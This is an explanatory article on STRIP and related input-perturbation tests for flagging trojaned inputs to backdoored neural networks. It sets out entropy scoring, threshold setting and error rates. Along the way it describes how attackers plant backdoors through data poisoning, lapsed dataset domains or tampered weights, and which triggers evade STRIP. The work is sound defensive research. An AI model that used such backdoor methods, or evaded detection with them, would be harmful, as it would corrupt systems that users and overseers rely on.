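# STRIP and related input-perturbation tests for detecting trojaned inputs at inference time

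## Trojaned models and the task of flagging their inputs

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks inputs to neural networks that may contain a hidden, deliberately planted fault. Such a network, called a *trojaned* or *backdoored* model, works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a secret pattern, the *trigger*. STRIP and related tests run while the model is in use. The defender makes many altered copies of each incoming input, runs the model on them, and treats the input as suspicious if the model's answers barely change. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test for image classifiers, and later work applied the idea to speech and text.

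A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It outputs a probability for each class, and these add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. A network for handwritten digits has ten classes, and for a clear 8 it might give 0.97 to class 8 and spread the remaining 0.03 over the other nine. Developers train the network on thousands of labelled examples, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) to shrink the gap between predictions and labels. They then measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on examples they kept out of training.

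### How a trojan gets into a model

Data poisoning is the most common way to insert a trojan in the research literature. The attacker adds the trigger to a small number of training examples and changes their labels to the *target class*, the class the attacker wants trojaned inputs to receive. Since the trigger is the one thing these examples have in common, the network can fit their labels by associating the trigger with the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack on a classifier of US street signs, which misclassified stop signs as speed limits when a particular sticker was on them. Even after they retrained the network for another task, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

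In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that a human checker would accept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that these attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that use wrong labels, but are a more realistic threat when the attacker has no control over labelling.

The share of training data an attacker needs to control varies widely. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites attacks that succeeded with 1% of the training data and others that needed only 0.005%. It also describes a practical way to deliver altered data. Some large public datasets are lists of files on many separate web domains. When a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve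 altered files to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

An untrusted supplier of the finished model has more ways to insert a trojan. Many users lack the computing power and skill to train a large network, so they send their data to a cloud service or download a network that someone else has trained. The supplier can poison the training run, edit the weights directly, or hide the trojan in the network's architecture, for instance by modifying a standard component. In all of these cases, the customer's own data may be clean.

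So far, the threat exists mostly in the laboratory. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in use by real attackers, and TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models from public repositories. People have uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code, but that is a different and cruder problem. The detection figures in this literature therefore come from trojans that researchers planted themselves, with triggers they chose.

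### A trojaned digit classifier

The example that Gao and colleagues use to explain their test is small enough to follow in full. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Acting as the attacker, they took 600 training images, stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed all 600 labels to 7. The square covers 1.15% of the image. They then trained a network of four layers, with about 81,000 parameters, on the poisoned images together with the clean ones. (Their description gives the training set as 50,000 images in one sentence and the clean part of it as 44,000 in the next. On either figure the poisoned share was a little over 1%.)

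The trojaned network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly. When the researchers added the square, it classified 99.86% of digits as 7, whatever they really were, and this second figure is the *attack success rate*. If f is the model, T is the operation that stamps the trigger on an image, and t is the target class, then clean accuracy is the share of test images x for which f(x) is the correct label, and the attack success rate is the share for which f(T(x)) = t. This definition counts a genuine 7 as a success even though the trigger has changed nothing, but that makes little difference when the rate is 99.86%.

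The researchers also trained the same kind of network without poisoned data, and it reached 98.62% accuracy on clean digits. The trojaned network did slightly better on this test, which is the one a customer would normally run, but the margin was small enough to be chance. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), the trojaned models lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less. Even a loss of that size would be hard for a customer to notice, because they receive only one model and have no clean version to compare it with.

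Clean accuracy misses the trojan because it depends only on f(x), and the trojan appears only in f(T(x)). A test set without triggers, however large, contains no information about f(T(x)). NIST contrasts trojan attacks with availability poisoning, in which the attacker wants to ruin the model for everyone. This lowers the standard performance measures, so monitoring them will usually reveal the attack.

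The customer also cannot simply try out triggers. Even if the customer somehow knew that the trigger was a three-by-three patch of purely black and white pixels, there would be 676 places to put it on an MNIST image and 512 ways to colour it, or about 346,000 candidates. A real attacker can use a patch of any shape, colour, size or position, or instead use a pair of glasses or a faint pattern over the whole picture.

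The square in this example is an *input-agnostic* trigger: it works on any digit. Plain poisoning tends to produce triggers of this kind. To confine a trigger to images from certain classes, the attacker has to add more training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Input-agnostic triggers are also convenient outside the laboratory, because the attacker can reuse the same sticker or pair of glasses. Other attackers compute a new trigger from each input, and STRIP has serious difficulty detecting these.

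### What the defender has to work with

Gao and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has full access to the training data and the model and can choose the trigger's pattern, size and location. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one, and has no trojaned samples to study, because an attacker would not supply the poisoned images along with the model.

The defender has the model and can run it on any input as often as time allows. STRIP uses only the model's output probabilities, which makes it a *black-box* test. Some later tests use only the predicted class. These *label-only* tests suit commercial services that return an answer without probabilities.

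The defender also has a small collection of clean samples, the *held-out clean set*. STRIP uses these samples both to alter incoming inputs and to establish how the model behaves on clean ones. This requirement is modest for everyday photographs, but Reese and colleagues point out that suitable data can be costly to obtain in medical imaging and other specialised fields. They also note that it matters whether the samples come from the model's intended domain.

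Whether the samples are clean also matters. One team in the TrojAI programme built a run-time defence that compares each input with 300 reference images and corrects the model's internal signals where they look wrong. With clean references from the right domain, about 18% of trojaned inputs still produced the attacker's answer. Replacing five of the 300 with poisoned images raised that to about 26%, and using references from another domain raised it to 29%. These numbers do not carry over to STRIP, which works differently, but its baseline for normal behaviour also depends on the defender's samples.

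Several other defences require the defender to have more, whether the training data, access to the network's internal activity, or examples of trojaned inputs. Reese and colleagues doubt that the last requirement is realistic, because attackers keep their triggers secret and change their methods.

### Filtering data, inspecting models and checking inputs

Defenders can look for a trojan in the training data, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive after deployment. These are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

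The first possible defense is to filter the training data. A typical method runs the training examples through a network and looks for a group whose internal representations differ clearly from those of the rest of their class. According to NIST, such filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. A customer who receives only a finished model cannot use them, and they cannot find a trojan that the supplier wrote directly into the weights.

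Model inspection takes place before deployment and ends in a verdict on the model as a whole. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, searches for the smallest change that would push all inputs into a given class, and repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the model is probably trojaned, and that change is a rough reconstruction of the trigger. This general approach, called trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful in TrojAI's competitions, but it takes a lot of computation and relies on the trigger being small and consistent. False alarms were also a persistent problem in the programme. A badly trained network can repeatedly misclassify one kind of input, which looks much like a trojan from the outside.

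A run-time check such as STRIP examines one input at a time. Its great advantage is that the attacker has to present the trigger to use the trojan, so any trigger is already in the image under test. A model inspector must instead search an enormous space for a pattern that may not exist. The run-time check adds computation, and so delay, to every input, though most inputs will be harmless. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that these checks can raise false alarms on legitimate but unusual inputs, and that attackers may design triggers specifically to defeat them.

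When the check flags an input, the system can refuse to act on the model's prediction, but how much this helps depends on the application. A door that opens by face recognition can stay shut until a guard arrives, whereas a self-driving car that rejects its classification of a road sign must still either brake or keep going. A genuine trojaned input also implies that somebody has planted a trojan in the model, so Gao and colleagues treat a detection as strong evidence that both the input and the model are trojaned.

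A flagged input is also worth keeping because it may contain the trigger, which the defender lacked, and investigators can use it to work out what the attacker intended. If they have the training data, they can also try to trace the attack detected in deployment back to the training examples responsible for it, which NIST calls poison forensics. Reese and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which a filter that needs little computation rejects suspicious inputs as they arrive and engineers later use those inputs to repair the model offline.

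Detecting a trojaned input does not change the model's weights, so the next one that goes undetected will still get the attacker's answer. A long period without alarms does not show that the model is free of trojans, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet. Removing a trojan is a separate problem, which Reese and colleagues describe as unsolved. Current repair methods can weaken a trojan, but they often reduce accuracy on clean inputs and cannot guarantee that the trojan is gone.

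To detect trojaned inputs at run time, the defender needs some sign of them that does not depend on knowing the trigger. STRIP relies on the idea that a trigger strong enough to determine the model's prediction for any input should still do so when that input is deliberately damaged. As the damage varies, the prediction should change for a clean image but stay the same for a trojaned one, and STRIP measures that difference with an entropy score.

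## How STRIP turns one input into an entropy score

STRIP perturbs an image by blending it with a second, clean image, and repeats this with a different second image each time. Gao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a handwritten 8. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and their trojaned digit classifier gave quite different predictions for the four blends. When they stamped the square trigger on the same 8 and blended it with the same four digits, the classifier predicted 7, the target class, every time. They found the same pattern with 1,000 blends each of a 7, a 0 and a 3, where the predictions varied for the clean versions but never changed for the trojaned ones.

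### The algorithm

Let x be the incoming image and N the number of perturbed copies. The defender's system then does the following:

1. It makes N copies of x.
2. For each copy, it draws an image at random from the held-out clean set and superimposes it on the copy.
3. It runs the model on the N perturbed copies, and on x itself, and records the probabilities.
4. It computes the entropy of each of the N predictions for the perturbed copies.
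5. It averages these N entropies. The average is the entropy score of x.
6. It flags x as trojaned if the score is at or below the detection threshold, which the defender has set beforehand from the scores of clean samples.

The score does not use the prediction for the unaltered x, which the application will use if STRIP raises no alarm. The procedure also needs no labels for the incoming image or the held-out ones. Because the held-out image is drawn at random, it sometimes belongs to the same class as x, about one time in ten with ten equally common classes. If x is clean, blending it with an image of the same class may not change the prediction much.

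Only the second step is specific to images. A follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), restated the algorithm for any kind of perturbation, such as replacing words in a text or mixing sounds into a recording, and kept the entropy formula unchanged.

### How strongly to blend

A linear blend computes each pixel of the perturbed copy as

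a × (pixel of the incoming image) + b × (pixel of the held-out image),

where a and b are fixed weights. Gao and colleagues name the software command they used, cv2.addWeighted from the OpenCV image library, but their paper does not give the weights. Anyone who repeats the test has to choose them, and the choice can cause errors in both directions. If b is too small, the held-out image is a faint ghost, a clean input keeps its original prediction, and the defender gets a false alarm. If a is too small, the trigger itself fades, the model stops responding to it, and a trojaned input looks clean.

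The white square on the digit images sits in a corner where most digits have only black background, so its brightness after blending depends heavily on the weights. It turns mid-grey in most blends when both weights are 0.5, but stays white when both are 1 and pixel values are capped at white. Both settings are reasonable, yet the trigger is much fainter under the first. The reimplementation of STRIP in TrojanZoo, a software library of trojan attacks and defences, sets a parameter named strip_alpha to 0.5 by default, according to the library's *input_filtering* documentation page.

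*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a competing test, argues that when STRIP superimposes a whole image, it inevitably mixes the trigger with other pixels, which can raise the entropy of a trojaned input to the level of a clean one. In its experiments, STRIP detected 96.32% of trojaned inputs on CIFAR-10 but only 73.95% on the GTSRB traffic signs and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, missed none of the 2,000 trojaned traffic signs in their own test. Different blending weights, triggers, models or thresholds could account for some of this gap.

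### From probabilities to bits

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For one perturbed copy, number n, the formula is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and the sum runs over all classes. A class with probability 0 contributes 0. Because the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. The maximum for M classes is log₂ M, which the model reaches when it gives every class the same probability. That is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 5.43 bits for the 43 classes of GTSRB.

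The score of the input is the average over all copies:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N.

Dividing by N keeps the score on the same scale whatever the number of copies, so its maximum is also log₂ M.

Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into three classes (stop, yield and speed limit), and an attacker has chosen "speed limit" as the target class. The defender tests a clean photograph of a stop sign and then one of the same sign with the trigger on it, using four copies of each. The probabilities below are invented.

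| Input | Copy | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.295 |
| Clean | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.500 |
| Clean | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.361 |
| Clean | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.157 |
| Trojaned | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.161 |
| Trojaned | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.222 |
| Trojaned | 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.081 |
| Trojaned | 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.335 |

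For the second clean copy, the base-2 logarithm of 0.25 is −2 and that of 0.50 is −1, so the entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The four clean entropies average 1.33 bits, not far below the three-class maximum of 1.58, while the four trojaned entropies average 0.20 bits. With an example threshold of 0.5 bits, the defender would pass the clean photograph and flag the trojaned one.

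A score is suspicious only if it is low compared with the scores of clean inputs on the same model. The invented trojaned input here scores 0.20 bits, but Gao and colleagues found that clean MNIST digits averaged almost the same, 0.196 bits, and that trojaned digits scored even lower.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

STRIP's formula averages the uncertainty within each separate prediction and does not compare one copy's prediction with another's. This differs from Gao and colleagues' description of the score as a measure of the randomness of the predicted classes. Other researchers have repeated their description. For example, *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of trojans in models that label every pixel of an image, explains STRIP as a check on the consistency of predictions.

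The difference is largest when the model predicts a class with probability 1 for every copy. Suppose it does this for four copies of a clean image and predicts a different class each time. The predicted classes vary as much as possible, but each prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, so the STRIP score is also 0. That is the lowest possible score, so the defender would flag the clean image as trojaned.

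A measure of the randomness of the predicted classes would be the *pooled entropy*, which is the entropy of the probabilities after averaging them across the copies. Here the average gives each of the four classes a probability of 0.25, so the pooled entropy is 2 bits.

An exact identity connects it to the STRIP score. Let qᵢ be the average of yᵢ over all copies. The pooled entropy is −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. Because qᵢ is an average, this equals the average over copies of −Σ yᵢ log₂ qᵢ. Subtracting the STRIP score, which is the average over copies of −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, leaves the average over copies of Σ yᵢ log₂ (yᵢ / qᵢ). This remainder measures how far the individual predictions lie from their common average. Therefore

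pooled entropy = average entropy + disagreement between copies.

The disagreement term is never negative, so the pooled entropy is at least as large as the STRIP score. The two are equal only when the model gives every copy the same probabilities. The table compares them in three extreme cases, each with four copies and four classes.

| Predictions for the four copies | Average entropy (STRIP) | Disagreement | Pooled entropy |
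|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and the same class each time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain, but a different class each time | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Evenly spread over all four classes each time | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In information theory, the disagreement term is a *mutual information*, the average number of bits someone would learn about the predicted class from being told which copy the model had seen. Before STRIP, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) applied the same subtraction to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool an ordinary, untrojaned model. It varies the model's parameters while keeping the input fixed, so the mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters. STRIP instead varies the superimposed image and leaves the parameters fixed, so the mutual information measures how much the prediction depends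 on that image.

The argument for STRIP rests on this dependence. The disagreement term measures it, and Gao and colleagues' formula leaves it out.

### Why the averaged score still works

The score separates clean from trojaned inputs because uncertainty within each blend and disagreement between blends usually rise together. A photograph of a stop sign blended with one of a yield sign contains evidence for both classes. The training data contained only single signs, so the network never learned to classify such blends confidently, and it often divides its probability between the two classes. Changing the second image also moves the probability to a different class. For the clean photograph in the worked example, the pooled entropy is 1.57 bits. The STRIP score accounts for 1.33 bits of this, and disagreement adds only about a quarter of a bit.

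When the trigger is effective, the network gives nearly all its probability to the target class for every blend, so the pooled entropy and the STRIP score are both small. For the trojaned photograph, the pooled entropy is 0.21 bits and the STRIP score is 0.20.

The reasoning depends on the model making uncertain predictions for blended clean images, and networks differ in how uncertain those predictions are. Gao and colleagues' average scores for clean inputs allow a rough comparison between networks. The last column gives a two-class probability split with the same entropy, to make the scores easier to picture.

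| Dataset | Average clean score (bits) | Maximum possible (bits) | Two-class split with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square trigger | 0.196 | 3.32 | 97% to 3% |
| GTSRB | 0.53 | 5.43 | 88% to 12% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller trigger | 0.97 | 3.32 | 60% to 40% |

The MNIST digit classifier was, on average, very confident about blended images of two digits. Its answers varied from blend to blend, but the averaged score reflected little of this variation, leaving only a narrow range between the typical clean score and zero for a threshold. This may explain why MNIST was the only one of the three datasets on which STRIP missed any trojaned inputs in Gao and colleagues' main tests, although three datasets are too few to establish this.

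Even on CIFAR-10, one of the 2,000 clean images scored only 0.029 bits over 100 blends, so the network must have been almost certain of its prediction for nearly every blend. The score does not show whether it predicted the same class each time or different classes for different blends.

Confidence can also change while the predicted classes stay the same. For example, a developer can multiply a network's final outputs by four just before the network converts them to probabilities. Accuracy would not change, but the first clean copy in the worked example would go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001, and its entropy would fall from 1.295 to 0.33 bits. The entropies of trojaned copies would fall too, so a threshold set on the altered model would compensate in part. But clean images whose blends all have a clear top class would score closer to zero, where the trojaned inputs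 are, and the average would come to depend on the few blends whose top classes are nearly tied.

Pooled entropy avoids this weakness, but when a trigger occasionally fails and the model confidently predicts another class, it is less reliable than average entropy. Suppose the trigger works on nine copies out of ten, but on the tenth the superimposed image covers it and the model is confident in another class. The average entropy remains 0 bits, while the pooled entropy rises to 0.47 bits, which might be enough to get the trojaned input past the threshold.

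The averaged score also requires probabilities. With labels alone, the defender can only treat each answer as certain, which gives every input a score of 0. A label-only version must instead count how often each class appears among the copies and compute the entropy of those counts, which is a form of pooled entropy.

### Different calculations under one name

Later papers and software do not always compute the same score for STRIP. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes the STRIP measure as the entropy of the average prediction, which is the pooled entropy. If its experiments follow this description, their values are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

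The supplement to *LIRA* (2021), a paper on an attack with learned, nearly invisible triggers, plots STRIP entropies for GTSRB on an axis from 10 to 16. With 43 classes, neither the average entropy across copies nor a pooled entropy can exceed 5.43 bits, so the plot must show some other quantity, which could be a sum over several copies. Comparing clean and trojaned inputs within the plot may still be sound, since both went through the same calculation, but readers cannot apply a threshold from another paper to these scores.

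The decision rule also varies. Gao and colleagues flag only inputs with low entropy. BackdoorBench, a software package for comparing trojan attacks and defences, uses both the smallest and the largest entropy among the clean samples as thresholds, according to its documentation page, *detection_infer.strip*. This rule also treats an input as suspicious if its entropy is higher than that of every clean sample, whereas the original test would pass it. The extra threshold could catch an attack that gives trojaned inputs unusually high entropy, but it could also raise the number of false alarms.

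Some models need a new definition of the score. A segmentation model, for example, makes a separate prediction for every pixel, such as whether it shows road, pedestrian or sky. *Poisoning the Pixels* adapted STRIP to these models by computing an entropy for each pixel and aggregating the values into one score per image. It tested this score on 250 clean and 250 trojaned images and concluded that entropy-based detection was ineffective against trojans in segmentation. The test covered only this adaptation, and a different way of aggregating the pixel entropies might give another result.

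### The number of copies

Because STRIP draws the superimposed images at random, the same input gets a slightly different score each time. More copies reduce this noise, but the model has to process each one. Gao and colleagues used 100 copies in their main experiments.

The defender has no trojaned samples to help choose the best N, so Gao and colleagues propose a rule that needs only clean ones. The defender scores many clean inputs with a small N, records the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they spread), and repeats this with larger and larger N. N is large enough when the standard deviation has nearly stopped changing.

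A short calculation explains why the curve flattens. Clean scores spread for two reasons. Some images have higher entropy than others however many blends the defender makes, and the random draws add noise on top. Let s be the standard deviation of the images' long-run averages, and let r be the typical standard deviation of the entropy from one blend of an image to the next. If the draws are independent, then

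variance of clean scores = s² + r² / N,

and the standard deviation is the square root of this. The noise term shrinks as N grows, while s² stays. With invented values of s = 0.15 and r = 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.32 at two copies, 0.20 at ten and 0.16 at a hundred. The first eight additional copies reduce it by 0.12, and the next ninety by only 0.04.

On GTSRB, Gao and colleagues varied N from 2 to 100 and found that about ten copies were enough. With ten copies, every trojaned input scored below every clean one, so a threshold between the two groups would have made no errors on that test. The standard deviation of the clean scores also levelled off at roughly ten copies.

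They report this agreement for one dataset and one trigger that worked on every trojaned test image. It may not hold for other datasets or triggers. The rule uses only the noise in clean scores. If a trigger survives only some blends, the scores of trojaned inputs will also be noisy, and the defender cannot measure that noise. A defender who suspects weaker triggers therefore has reason to use more copies than the rule gives.

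TrojanZoo uses 64 copies by default, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a general library for testing the security of machine-learning models, uses 20. Two evaluations that each use "STRIP with default settings" may therefore differ in how noisy their scores are, as well as in how they blend the images.

### Running time

Gao and colleagues measured STRIP's delay on the GTSRB traffic signs with a ResNet20, a compact image network of about 277,000 parameters, on a Tesla K80 GPU from a free cloud service. With ten copies, STRIP took 6.125 ms, including 0.1 ms to make the blends and 6.025 ms to run the model on them. A prediction without STRIP took 4.63 ms.

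The STRIP paper reports that STRIP takes 1.32 times as long as the original prediction. This ratio compares the check alone (6.125 ms) with the prediction alone (4.63 ms). A system that makes its prediction and then runs the check needs 10.755 ms, or 2.32 times as long as before. Its slowdown is therefore 132%, not the 32% that the published figure might suggest.

Processing ten copies takes much less time than ten separate predictions, which would have taken about 46 ms, because graphics processors handle images more efficiently in a batch than one by one. The system can also include the original image in that batch, or run the copies on several duplicates of the model at once, as Gao and colleagues suggest for applications that need very low latency. This shortens the wait, but with ten copies the hardware still processes eleven images for every one that arrives.

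Gao and colleagues timed the check with ten copies, but the error rates in their main tests come from a hundred. At the same speed per image, a hundred copies would add about 61 ms, although larger batches might reduce this. GTSRB is the only dataset on which they report that ten copies separated clean and trojaned inputs perfectly.

For a small network, a few extra milliseconds may be acceptable even in a vehicle. For a large one, the main objection to the method becomes the computation needed to run the model many times for each input. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* gives this as the other argument for its own test, which runs the model only twice per input, once on the original image and once on a single altered version, and compares the two predictions.

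## How thresholds, error rates and separation scores are read

STRIP flags an input as trojaned when its entropy falls below a threshold the defender chooses, and every error rate that researchers report for STRIP depends on that threshold. The defender has only clean samples, so they set the threshold by choosing a *false rejection rate* (FRR), the share of clean inputs the test may flag by mistake.

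### Setting the threshold from clean scores

In the original method, Gao and colleagues pick an FRR first, such as 1%, and assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The threshold is the point with 1% of the curve's area below it:

threshold = μ − z × σ,

where μ is the mean of the clean scores, σ is their standard deviation, and z depends on the chosen FRR. It is 1.881 for 3%, 2.054 for 2% and 2.326 for 1%.

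For the digit classifier with the square trigger, clean scores had a mean of 0.196 bits and a standard deviation of 0.074. The threshold for a 1% FRR is therefore 0.196 − 2.326 × 0.074 ≈ 0.024 bits. Gao and colleagues report 0.026, and rounding in the mean and standard deviation could explain the difference.

The formula fails if the defender wants far fewer false alarms. For an FRR of 0.05%, z is 3.291 and the threshold is −0.048 bits. Entropy is never negative, so this threshold would flag nothing, and Gao and colleagues left the setting out of their tests. Any FRR below about 0.4% also gives a negative threshold, because zero is 2.65 standard deviations below the mean and the fitted normal curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below that point. The curve is therefore a poor fit at the low end, where the threshold has to go.

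The normal fit looks better on CIFAR-10 with the smaller trigger, where clean scores averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30. The lowest of the 2,000 clean scores was 0.029, which is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, one or two scores out of 2,000 would be expected to fall that low.

In their follow-up paper on images, text and speech, Gao and colleagues replaced the curve with a ranking. They sort the scores of 2,000 clean inputs and use the 20th lowest as the threshold for a 1% FRR, the 10th lowest for 0.5%, and the lowest for a nominal 0%. The 0% setting still rejects one clean input in 2,000 because STRIP also flags scores equal to the threshold. Ranking works for any shape of distribution and cannot produce a negative threshold.

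The choice of method matters most when a few clean inputs have unusually low scores. Gao and colleagues encountered this with a model that sorts consumer complaints, in which they had planted ten triggers. At an FRR of 0.5% or 1%, a large share of trojaned inputs passed for some triggers, because a few clean complaints had scores close to zero and lowered the ranked threshold. At an FRR of 5%, fewer than 3% of trojaned inputs passed for every trigger.

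To see how the two methods respond, suppose that 1,970 of 2,000 clean scores follow a normal curve with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.25, and the other 30 lie between 0.01 and 0.03.

- Ranking puts the 1% threshold at about 0.02 bits. It flags 20 clean inputs, as intended, but a trojaned input with a score of 0.10 passes.
- The normal fit includes the 30 outliers, which lower the mean to 0.985 and raise the standard deviation to 0.275. The threshold is then 0.345 bits. It catches the trojaned input, but it flags all 30 outliers and about nine other clean inputs, so the true FRR is 1.9%.

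An FRR that comes from a normal fit is a target, and the actual rate can be quite different. Setting the threshold by ranking the clean inputs' entropies keeps the rate closer to the target but may let more trojaned inputs through. Gao and colleagues suggest scoring more clean inputs, because ones with extremely low entropy are rare. This helps if the sample happened to contain too many of them. But if 1.5% of all clean inputs really score that low, a threshold set for a 1% FRR will still fall among their scores, however many samples the defender collects.

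### How far a clean sample can be trusted

If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n clean scores, a new clean input from the same source has exactly a k / (n + 1) chance of scoring at or below it, provided no two scores are equal. This is because the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places among the ranked scores. For the 20th lowest of 2,000 scores, the chance is just under 1%.

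Recent detectors use this argument under the name *split-conformal calibration*. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a device by reading screenshots, and guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1% on clean steps. That limit applies to the average over all the clean sets the defender might have drawn. If the threshold is the 20th lowest score in a set of 2,000, its true FRR will lie between about 0.6% and 1.5% in 95% of cases. With 100 clean samples, a 1% target leaves only the lowest score as a threshold, and its true FRR could be as high as 3.6%. With fewer than 99 samples, no threshold chosen by rank can guarantee 1%.

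*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested thresholds based on 20, 30, 50 and 100 clean samples, with a target FRR of 5%. Detection of trojaned inputs remained high with a few dozen samples, and larger sets did not improve it. False alarms are harder to control with so few samples. If a defender uses the most suspicious of 20 clean scores as the threshold, the 95% range for the true FRR runs from 0.1% to 17%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a detector for models that take images and text. The detector caught close to 100% of trojaned inputs at every threshold tested, and a larger clean set mainly reduced false alarms. When clean and trojaned scores lie far apart, a badly placed threshold can raise false alarms and still catch nearly all trojaned inputs.

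Gao and colleagues set a new threshold for each model because typical clean scores differ between models. At a 1% FRR, the threshold was 0.026 bits for the MNIST model and 0.28 bits for a CIFAR-10 model. Even for a single model, a threshold is valid only while clean inputs resemble the held-out clean set. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) explicitly assumes that the clean data used for validation and the clean data met in use have the same distribution. A new camera or a different group of users can break this assumption. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares each language-model query with the mean and standard deviation of clean traffic, and proposes rolling recalibration to handle such changes.

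A good threshold is harder to set for filters that screen training data, because it can also depend on how much of the data is poisoned. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that users seldom know this proportion. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) compared five such filters with thresholds set on clean data. When the data was poisoned, the false alarm rate stayed near 5% for only three of them.

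### Two kinds of error, and their several names

The *false acceptance rate* (FAR) is the share of trojaned inputs that pass as clean. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. For the square trigger on MNIST, Gao and colleagues report that the FAR is 0.75% when the FRR is 3%, 1.1% when the FRR is 2%, and 1.85% when the FRR is 1%.

The STRIP paper says that a 1% FRR always kept the FAR below 1%, but its own results include an exception, the square trigger, with a FAR of 1.85%. When the paper compares STRIP with other methods, it gives a FAR of 0.46%, which equals the average of 1.85% and three zeros and hides the exception.

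Many later papers use the vocabulary of medical testing, in which a trojaned input is a "positive". The terms correspond as follows.

| Quantity | In the STRIP papers | In many other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean inputs flagged | FRR | False positive rate (FPR) |
| Share of trojaned inputs passed | FAR | False negative rate, or miss rate |
| Share of trojaned inputs flagged | 1 − FAR | True positive rate (TPR), recall, or detection rate |
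| Share of alarms that are correct | No special name | Precision |

FAR and FRR are easy to confuse, partly because FAR can be misread as "false alarm rate", which would be the FRR. Papers may also define the two terms differently. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also reports a "backdoored data rejection rate", with values equal to 1 − FRR. By the STRIP definitions, the share of trojaned inputs rejected is 1 − FAR, so comparing the two papers' results requires checking how each defines its rates.

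### ROC curves, AUROC and the gap between the groups

FRR and FAR describe a test at one threshold. To compare tests over all thresholds, researchers plot the share of trojaned inputs caught against the share of clean inputs flagged for each threshold. This gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. For example, four clean inputs might have entropy scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and three trojaned inputs scores of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.6, where lower entropy is more suspicious. The first two trojaned inputs score lower than all four clean ones, and the third scores lower than two of them, so the trojaned input scores lower in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of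 0.15 catches two trojaned inputs with no false alarms, but catching the third requires raising the threshold to 0.6, which flags half the clean inputs.

Gao and colleagues often report a simpler measure of separation, the gap between the lowest clean score and the highest trojaned score. For a large trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest clean score was 0.092 bits and the highest trojaned score was 0.005 bits. When the lowest clean score is higher, as it is here, the groups do not overlap, so the AUROC is 1 and some threshold makes no errors on those inputs.

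The gap is the difference between the lowest-scoring clean input and the highest-scoring trojaned input, so testing more inputs can narrow it but not widen it. With a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image as the trigger, the two scores were 0.0035 and 0.0024, about a thousandth of a bit apart. Gao and colleagues count this as 0% FRR and 0% FAR, but a slightly larger test could easily have closed the gap.

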